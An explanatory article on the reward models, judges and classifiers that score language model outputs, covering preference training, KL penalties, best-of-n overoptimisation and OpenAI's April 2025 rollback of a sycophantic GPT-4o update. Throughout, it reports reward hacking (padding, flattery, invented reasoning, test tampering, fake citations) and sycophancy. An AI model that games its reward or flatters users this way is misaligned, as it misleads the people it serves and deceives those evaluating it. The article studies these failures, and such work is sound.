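# Reward models, judges and classifiers that shape language model outputs

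## What reward models, judges and classifiers are, and where they act

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that run these models also train other models to score or label what the chatbots write or do. They can use the scores to steer a chatbot's training and the labels to stop a reply before the user reads it. Critic is a convenient umbrella term for any learned model that does this scoring or labelling. The word usually has a narrower meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a model that estimates the reward still to come from a half-written reply, which others call a value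 function. The four kinds of critic in the wide sense are reward models, classifiers, probes and judges.

A reward model takes a prompt and a finished reply and returns one number, higher for a better reply. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually build one by adding a small layer to a language model. The layer converts the model's internal state at the last token of the reply into the score. Scoring a reply requires only one pass over the text, so it takes much less computation than writing the reply. Finer-grained versions exist for mathematics and other reasoning tasks. An outcome reward model estimates at every token whether the final answer will be right, and a process reward model gives a score at the end of each reasoning step.

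A classifier takes a piece of text (a user's message, a chatbot's reply, a post on a social network) or an action that a model is about to perform, and outputs a probability for each of a set of classes, such as allowed and blocked. A probe is a small classifier that takes the language model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds little computation.

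A judge is a general language model with a grading rubric in its prompt, and it needs no additional training. Lambert reprints an influential example of such a prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The judge receives a user's question and two replies, then gives a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. The prompt also includes instructions not to favour a reply for its position, its length or the name of the assistant, which suggests that language models are prone to these biases. A company can change a judge's standards by rewriting the rubric, whereas changing a reward model's standards requires new data and another round of training. However, Lambert reports that judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

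These forms overlap. A judge that can answer only "allowed" or "blocked" acts as a classifier, and so does a reward model with a cut-off score. A program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution also produces a reward, but it is not a critic because it was not trained on examples.

Reward models came to language models from work on simulated robots and video games. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had contractors watch pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and pick the better one. A reward model learned to predict the choices, and a second program learned to act in ways that maximised the predicted reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the second program's interactions with its environment, which took them between half an hour and five hours. *Fine-Tuning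 Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text, with people choosing one of four passages. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare replies, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the language model is trained against the reward model. Labelers preferred the replies of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Toxicity classifiers were already in use for measurement, and the paper used one, the Perspective API, to measure how toxic its models' replies were. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used RLHF to train it.

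### How a reward model learns from pairs of replies

Reward models learn from comparisons because people can readily supply them. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that users are often better at picking the better of two replies than at writing a good one. Christiano and colleagues found that in some of their tasks people also gave comparisons more easily than absolute scores.

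To turn choices into numbers, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every reply has a hidden strength r, and that the stronger reply usually wins a comparison but not always:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. The Elo ratings of chess players follow the same idea, with a gap in points standing for a chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people really made become as probable as possible, which amounts to making this loss small on average over all the pairs:

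Loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a user asks why bread dough rises. Reply A explains that yeast gives off gas, while reply B only mentions yeast. A half-trained reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model gives an 82% chance that a labeler prefers A. If the labeler chooses A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the labeler chooses B, the loss is −log 0.18, or about 1.70. The training step then raises the score of the chosen reply and lowers the score of the rejected one. The size of the push equals the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen, which is 0.18 if the labeler chose A and 0.82 if the labeler chose B, so the push is about four and a half times as large when the labeler chooses B.

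Scores of 102 and 100.5 would have given the same 82%, because the formula uses only the difference between them. The training data never compare replies to different prompts, so a score of 2.0 on a question about bread may not mean the same quality as a score of 2.0 on a question about tax. The scale also has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues had to set one by shifting the scores until the replies written by their labelers averaged 0. A reward model of this kind is good for ranking replies to the same prompt, but less reliable when used alone to decide whether a reply is acceptable.

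How well the method can work depends on how much people agree. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and the reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts. Two labelers agreed on a pair 72.6% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of the labelers whose rankings it was trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%, so it matched a labeler's choices about as often as another labeler did. Christiano and colleagues accounted for some of this noise in their model by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however clear the difference.

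### Where a critic acts

A company can put a critic to work in five places:

1. As a reward in training. The language model writes replies, the critic scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights (its parameters, the numbers that training sets) so that high-scoring replies become more likely.
2. In the choice among replies. The model writes several replies to one prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. With n replies this is best-of-n.
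3. In the choice among prompts. A search program tries different wordings of the instructions that the model receives, and keeps the wording whose replies score best.
4. As a filter on text. The critic checks a user's message, a reply or a public post, and the company blocks or removes what it flags.
5. As a gate on actions. An agent, meaning a language model that runs commands, edits files or uses other software, proposes an action, and the action goes ahead only if the critic passes it.

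Only the reward in training changes the language model's weights. Rejection sampling is a mixed case, because developers use the critic to select the best-scoring replies and then train the model to imitate them, which also changes the weights. Changes to the weights affect every later conversation, whether or not the critic is still running, and undoing them means more training or going back to an older version. A company can switch off a filter or make it stricter immediately, but has to run it on everything it is meant to cover.

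The same type of critic can be used in different places. Sun and van der Schaar show how a single reward model can be used to discard weak replies, improve prompts, and supply the reward for further training. A judge's grade can also serve directly as the reward, without first training a reward model on it. Besta and colleagues list this among the standard variants.

### Raising the score without losing the model

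Training a language model only to maximise its average score from a critic can make it collapse into producing a single text, even if the critic is perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain why in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If one reply has the highest score, the model maximises its average by giving that reply every time, because any probability left on the second-best reply lowers the average. In practice, the writing becomes less fluent, less varied and more repetitive, which researchers have observed in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code.

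The standard remedy is to charge for distance from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage of training:

Objective = average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y a reply, π the model in training and π₀ the reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. We can estimate it by sampling many replies from π, taking the logarithm of how many times more probable each reply is under π than under π₀, and averaging the results. The divergence is 0 when the two models are identical, and large when π often writes things that π₀ would almost never write. β is the penalty for each unit of divergence.

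This objective has an exact solution. The best possible model, π₁, gives each reply the probability

π₁(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, it is the reference model tilted towards high scores. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a recent version of it: a little algebra turns the objective into a constant minus β times the divergence between the model in training and the tilted distribution, and that is largest when the two are the same.

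Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies. The table shows each reply's score, its probability under the reference model, and its probability after the tilt for three values of β. Probabilities are rounded to whole percentages.

| Reply | Score | Reference model | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70% | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| B | 1 | 25% | 26% | 29% | 8% |
| C | 3 | 5% | 6% | 42% | 89% |

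When β is 10, the penalty for divergence is so large that the model barely changes, while at 0.5 the model moves far toward collapse. At β = 1, the reference model has an average score of 0.40 and no penalty. A model that always gives reply C scores 3, but its penalty is almost exactly 3 because the reference model gives that reply only one time in twenty. The tilted model has an average score of 1.55 and a penalty of 0.68, so its net score of 0.87 is the highest of the three.

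Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, in which the reference model is the prior belief about what a good reply looks like and the scores are evidence that revises it. Their interpretation applies to both training and filtering. If the factor exp(r/β) is replaced with 1 for acceptable replies and 0 for all others, the formula gives the reference model's distribution with the unacceptable replies removed and the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. A system that discards each unacceptable reply and draws another produces exactly this distribution without changing the model's weights.

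### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

Training favours high-scoring replies even when their scores are mistaken. If reply C got its 3 because labelers tend to like a confident tone, training makes C common whether or not it is true. The score that training optimises is called the proxy reward, and it is meant to stand for the true reward, the quality that nobody can write down in full. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors, without a matching gain in true reward.

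Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat wordiness, flattery, invented reasoning and tampering with tests as ways of exploiting the same gap between the proxy reward and the true goal. Changing the source of the reward does not close this gap. If a judge replaces human comparisons, the reward inherits the judge's blind spots. An automatic check of the final answer is harder to dispute, but it gives full marks to a lucky guess with a made-up derivation.

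Researchers have proposed different formal definitions of reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward hackable if there are two ways of behaving that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner values these results at 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is not hackable, because although it gives some unequal results the same score, it never ranks a worse result above a better one.

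Such safe omissions are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, as a language model does, a proxy is unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant, meaning that it stays the same whatever the system does. By this standard every useful reward model is hackable, so the standard cannot be used to distinguish good reward models from bad ones.

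*Correlated Proxies* (2024) takes a more practical approach, calling a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base model. Under the resulting test, stated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), reward hacking occurs when the model that is best by the proxy does worse, by the true reward, than the model that training started from. This test is useful for identifying real harm, but it is narrower than the common use of "reward hacking". If a chatbot's scores climb while its replies get longer but no better, it has hacked its reward in the common sense, but the test would not count this as hacking.

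The correlation also explains why the KL penalty helps. Labelers for InstructGPT mostly compared replies written by models close to the reference model, so the reward model scores such replies most reliably. The penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model, but it cannot correct wrong scores there, and Lambert regards some over-optimisation as unavoidable whenever the reward is a learned model. Skalse and colleagues describe a typical pattern, which others had plotted for video games and simulated tasks, in which proxy and true reward rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising, so monitoring only the proxy gives no warning. Other remedies include reward shaping, which means changing, combining or adding to the reward signals. Reward hacking can also happen without changing the model's weights, because picking the highest-scoring reply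 or prompt is also optimisation and can exploit the same errors.

### Thresholds and error rates

A filter or gate turns a score into a decision by acting when the score is above a threshold. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks, and its false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of harmful items it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but blocks more harmless items, and raising it does the opposite, so reducing both error rates requires a better classifier.

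When harm is rare, even a classifier with a low false positive rate can produce mostly wrong flags. Suppose that 100 of 10 million exchanges with a chatbot are harmful, and that a classifier has a miss rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. It catches 95 of the harmful exchanges but also flags about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1.9% of its 5,095 or so flags are correct.

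The cause is the base rate, the share of exchanges that are harmful. If one exchange in a hundred were harmful, the same classifier with the same error rates would catch 95,000 harmful exchanges and wrongly flag 4,950 harmless ones, so 95% of its flags would be right. At the original base rate, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about one in 105,000 to get even half of its flags right while still catching 95 harmful exchanges. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because the classifier is right on 99.95% of exchanges, but a program that never flags anything would be right on 99.999%.

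The miss rate is also much harder to measure than the false positive rate. People can review a sample of the flags and count the wrong ones. But the five missed exchanges are among 9,994,905 that raised no flag, and a random check of 10,000 of those would most likely find none of them. So companies estimate the miss rate using harmful examples that they collect or write themselves, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those examples resemble what users send.

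Whether 5,000 false flags are too many depends on what happens after a flag. If every flag blocks a reply, the classifier blocks about 53 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. A fallback makes false flags less disruptive by passing the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute screens all 10 million exchanges and sends only the 5,100 or so that it flags to a classifier that uses more.

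## Picking the reply that a reward model scores highest

Best-of-n is a way to use a reward model to improve a chatbot's replies without training the chatbot further. Its only setting is n, the number of replies the chatbot writes independently to each prompt. The reward model scores these replies, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This takes n times as much writing as a single reply, though the chatbot can write the replies in parallel.

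### How far selection moves the replies

Selection changes which replies users see, and KL divergence measures by how much. Rank every reply that the chatbot could write by its score, and let u be a reply's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in between. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. The derivative of this, n × uⁿ⁻¹, is the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of a reply at position u. With n = 16, the top reply becomes 16 times as likely, while a reply in the middle of the ranking becomes 2,048 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the replies that selection returns gives the formula

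KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. For n = 16, the formula gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats. The formula is exact if no single reply has a noticeable probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is otherwise an upper bound on the divergence. For example, if a chatbot always writes the same reply, the divergence is 0 for any n because there is nothing to choose between.

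### Why quality rises and then falls

Suppose one in 100 of a chatbot's replies to some prompt is bad but gets the top score, perhaps because it cites impressive sources that do not exist. Best-of-n returns a bad reply if any of the n draws is bad, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Suppose also that bad replies have a true quality of 0, that the other replies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model ranks those other replies perfectly. The average quality of the returned reply is then 0.99ⁿ × n/(n + 1). The first factor is the chance that no draw is bad, and the second is the average quality of the best of n ordinary replies.

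| Replies drawn (n) | Bound on the KL divergence (nats) | Chance of returning a bad reply | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47% | 0.52 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 92% | 0.08 |

Drawing more replies helps at first because the best of four ordinary replies is much better than a single one. But going from 64 ordinary replies to 256 raises the average quality of the best one only from 0.985 to 0.996, while the chance of a bad reply among them nearly doubles. True quality peaks at nine or ten replies and then falls while the average reward model score keeps rising, so this is a case of reward hacking.

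The usual test of a reward model, its accuracy on pairs of replies, would not reveal this flaw. This model misranks a pair only when exactly one of the replies is bad, so it is right on 98% of random pairs, compared with about 72% for InstructGPT's reward model. *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that developers grade reward models by averages such as this accuracy, but the result of best-of-n depends on the highest-scoring replies, a group that shrinks as n grows. In its analysis, errors in that group determine whether more draws can do harm at all, and the correlation between score and quality determines the n at which the harm appears. The paper therefore proposes a separate audit of the top scores.

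### Measuring the curve

Researchers had often observed this rise and fall, but collecting enough human judgements to measure it was expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense by using a model in place of people. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then used a proxy to select replies and the gold model to measure their quality.

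For best-of-n, the gain in gold score over a single draw followed the curve

R(d) = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL

Here α is the rate at which selection improves replies at the start, and β is the strength of the effect that later reverses the gain. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 replies, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the result well.

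Larger proxies and those trained on more data reached higher peak gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues also trained chatbots against the proxies with reinforcement learning. The gold score again rose and then fell, but reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. In their setup, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

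Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if the longer answer was always the better one in the training pairs, the reward model learns to favour length, and keeps favouring it in answers that are already far too long. Random noise alone would not cause the fall. If a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score still means higher expected quality. When the noise varies as much as quality does, quality rises on average by half as much as the score.

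Their gold standard was a model, so the curve leaves out any difference between its scores and what people want. The models also belong to the GPT-3 generation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 8,192 replies to each of 128 test prompts. They varied the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that any n reached. This peak rose with more comparisons, but doubling their number added little, because the peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. For the smallest proxy this formula had an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. The plain logarithm reached 0.990, so the exact formula remains uncertain, but growth in proportion to the number of comparisons fitted badly,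 at 0.571.

### Choosing the strength of selection

If quality rises to a single peak and then declines, a company can try to stop at the peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied when there is a peak and how to find it. They compare the decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever overestimated the item most. Similarly, the reply with the highest score is often one that the reward model overrates.

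The effect of stronger selection on average quality depends on how true quality changes with the reward model's score. If quality rises with the score at both the low and high ends, stronger selection keeps helping. If it rises at the low end but falls at the high end, average quality climbs to a peak and then declines, and reward hacking has been called inevitable in this case. If it falls at the low end but rises at the high end, average quality first falls and then rises, which has been called reward grokking. If quality falls at both ends, any selection does harm.

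Their theorem is too broad because it allows only one peak or trough for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose that the top 0.1% of replies by score are good, the rest of the top 5% are bad, the next 25% are good and the remaining 70% are bad. If n is the number of replies sampled, the chance of returning a good one is 25% at n = 1, 61% at 5, 13% at 50 and 95% at 3,000, so it has both a peak and a trough. Average quality does have at most one peak or trough as n increases if quality itself changes direction at most once along the ranking.

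Because n is a whole number, the strength of selection in best-of-n can only change in steps. Two variants give finer control. Soft best-of-n draws n replies and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 the scores have no effect, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced, draws one reply plus a random number of extra replies, where that number follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring reply.

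Best-of-Poisson is useful because it closely imitates the tilted distribution, the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. Sampling from that distribution directly is impractical because its normalising constant is a sum over every possible reply. When Best-of-Poisson and the tilted distribution have the same average score, their divergences from the original model differ by at most 0.007 nats, assuming that scores are spread evenly. A company can thus test the effect of different penalties by changing μ, without training a new model for each one.

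Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune for setting n, λ or μ. It needs a sample of replies with both proxy scores and true scores. The true scores can come from a stronger critic that takes too much compute to run on every reply. HedgeTune converts each proxy score into a position in the ranking, calculates how average true quality changes with n, λ or μ, and finds the value where the rate of change is zero. In the example of the one bad reply in 100, that value is n ≈ 9.5.

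Khalaf and colleagues first tested 60,000 replies to one prompt, reversing the relation between score and quality among the top 5%. From around n = 50, well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In a more realistic test, they trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong, and scored 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. Where reward hacking occurred, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the peak true reward without the later decline. In runs where the proxy was always at odds with true quality, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the reward model.

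HedgeTune can only correct for errors that show up in its sample. If one reply in 100 is bad, a sample of 100 replies has a 37% chance of containing no bad ones, and HedgeTune would then set no limit on n. The best setting can also depend on the kind of error. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test of soft selection in robot control, with 75 candidates per choice. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and the improvement was modest. For problems with checkable answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme value statistics to work out when more draws help or hurt. On datasets with reward hacking, its method did better than standard best-of-n and used much less computation.

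### Marking down unusual replies

If the worst errors are in replies unlike the training data, a company can lower the scores of such replies. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a second, smaller network. They train it to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary replies from the chatbot. Its predictions are close for replies of that kind and worse for unusual ones, so the prediction error indicates how unusual a reply is. The method subtracts this error from the score:

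Cautious score = r(x, y) − λ × prediction error

Training the second network requires prompts but no labels. In reinforcement learning, researchers have used the same kind of error with the opposite sign, as a bonus that makes a program explore unfamiliar situations.

Yu and colleagues had a chatbot with 3 billion parameters generate up to 512 answers to each question in three tests: GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks). They trained the second network only on GSM8K. In the table, the first figure is the highest accuracy at any n and the second is the accuracy at n = 512.

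| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

In one GSM8K problem, the reward model gave a long but wrong answer the highest score of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On the two other tests, using the penalty alone, which picks the most typical answer, worked better than any method that used the reward model's scores.

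The method assumes that the critic makes its errors on unusual replies. If a chatbot often flatters its users and the labelers like that, flattering replies are typical and keep their high scores. A reply that is unusual because it is better than the rest loses points. Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats best-of-n, but only for a simplified linear model and under strong conditions.

### Averaging critics and filtering first

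Another remedy is to average the scores of several critics, so that a reply cannot win by exploiting the errors of just one. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that the benefit depends on how far the critics share their errors. If J critics have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

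With ρ = 0, four critics reduce the variance to a quarter. With ρ = 0.5, they reduce it only to 62.5%, and adding more critics can't reduce it below half. Afrin and Shihab estimated that panels of four real critics reduced the variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would.

Comparing the scores of several reward models can reveal only the errors they don't share. If every model scores confident replies one point too high, the scores are the same as they would be if confident replies were actually one point better. Detecting a shared error like this requires an outside measure of quality, such as known answers.

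Afrin and Shihab tested panels drawn from five critics on GSM8K, with 32 candidate answers per problem. Choosing the answer with the highest average score from all five critics gave a correct answer on 10% of the 120 test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single critics did on average (95% confidence interval: 0.3 to 5.8). About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so the panel missed most of the available gains. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores was clearly better than the plain average at picking correct answers. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the results may not carry over to stronger models.

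A company can also run a safety classifier first and apply best-of-n to the replies that pass. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) proves that this can fail even when the classifier's average error is tiny. If the unsafe replies that get through are more likely than safe ones to have extremely high scores, best-of-n becomes almost certain to pick an unsafe reply as n grows. In the example with one bad reply in 100, a filter that catches 90% of the bad replies lowers the chance of returning one at n = 256 from 92% to 23%, but the chance is back up to 92% at n = 2,560.

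### Good overall agreement, poor choices

Best-of-n also requires a critic that can distinguish between replies to the same prompt, which a common check, correlation across all replies, does not measure. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used GPT-5 as a judge to grade four replies to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Across all replies, the judge's grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, a level that teams often accept. But picking the reply with the highest grade achieved only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. The judge picked the best reply 31.6% of the time, against 25% for chance. The reference scores are stand-ins for true quality, not direct human votes.

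The overall correlation was misleading because differences between prompts accounted for most of the variation, 81% in the reference scores and 74% in the judge's grades. Some prompts get good replies from every model and others get poor ones, and a judge's grades can match the reference scores on this without identifying the best reply to a given prompt. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful replies to the test, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing between similar replies.

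Part of the problem was that the judge used only about 20 different grades and gave both replies the same grade in 67% of pairs, which left many choices to chance. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking the judge to compare the two replies directly reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. Direct comparison assumes that the judge can tell the replies apart but that its grades are too coarse to show the difference. In a stricter test, which used four replies and accounted for the resources used by every comparison, direct comparison did worse than separate grades.

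The improvement also depended on the judge. On a sample of 500 prompts, choosing replies with GPT-5.2 achieved 69.4% of the possible improvement, compared with 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. For all five judges tested, the overall correlation was higher than the correlation within prompts. Companies usually draw all n replies from one chatbot. Landesberg tried this in a small pilot with 24 prompts, using GPT-5.2's grades as the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge's choices achieved only 2.2% of the possible improvement.

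## User ratings as a reward in the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had already reported it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose feedback on poems, arguments and mathematics changed with the user's stated opinion of the text. OpenAI traced the problem in GPT-4o to reward signals that it had chosen and weighted itself.

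### Several rewards added together

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The second and longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trains ChatGPT updates. OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good replies written by people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning with several rewards, which measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The choice of rewards and their weights shapes how the finished model behaves.

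The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations with the same user. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI did not publish the reward's formula, but the natural method is to train a reward model to predict the clicks.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are attractive as training data. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that users supply ratings for free. But these ratings carry different information from the comparisons that InstructGPT's labelers made. The user sees one reply instead of several, is rating an answer to their own message, and usually rates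 it before finding out whether the advice was any good.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the shift. It did not say what the primary signal measures or how much influence it lost. It called this explanation an "early assessment" and said each change "may have played a part". In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, dated 29 April, OpenAI more simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account includes an experiment, such as retraining the same model without the ratings, that would separate the effects of the changes, so the explanation is still an informed guess, though a plausible one from the people with the best access to the evidence.

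It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years. But OpenAI had described such data as an ordinary part of how it trains its models. The new step may have been to base a separate reward on the ratings.

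### When the flattering reply wins

An invented example shows how a change of weights can reverse what training favours. Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid reply points out the flaw and scores 0.8 on the primary signal but only 0.4 on predicted user ratings. A flattering reply calls the plan brilliant and scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

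Candid = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w = 0.8 − 0.4w

Flattering = 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The totals are equal at w = 0.375, and the flattering reply scores higher when ratings have more weight than that. The table's last column gives the share of flattering replies after training, assuming the model initially writes both replies equally often and training includes a KL penalty with β = 0.1.

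| Weight of ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Flattering share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 27% |
| 37.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 73% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 95% |

Flattery becomes more common long before the flattering reply scores higher than the candid one. With ratings weighted at 25%, the candid reply still has the higher total, but the model flatters about five times as often as it would without ratings.

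The example also shows how changes that seem harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose two teams each propose a new signal that takes 25% of the total weight from the primary signal and scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher than the candid one. With either signal alone, the candid reply still leads by 0.1. With both, the primary signal keeps half of the weight, and the flattering reply leads by 0.1. This would fit OpenAI's statement that each change had looked beneficial individually.

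### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

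Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. This was quick but could only partly fix the sycophancy, because it was in the model's weights. On Monday 28 April OpenAI started to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, a process that took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first, and Altman promised it to paying users later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

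### Why the tests passed

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of prompts, and safety tests, which mostly dealt with malicious users. It also asked experienced staff to try the model and ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with those of the old one. The offline results generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI required for a release tracked sycophancy.

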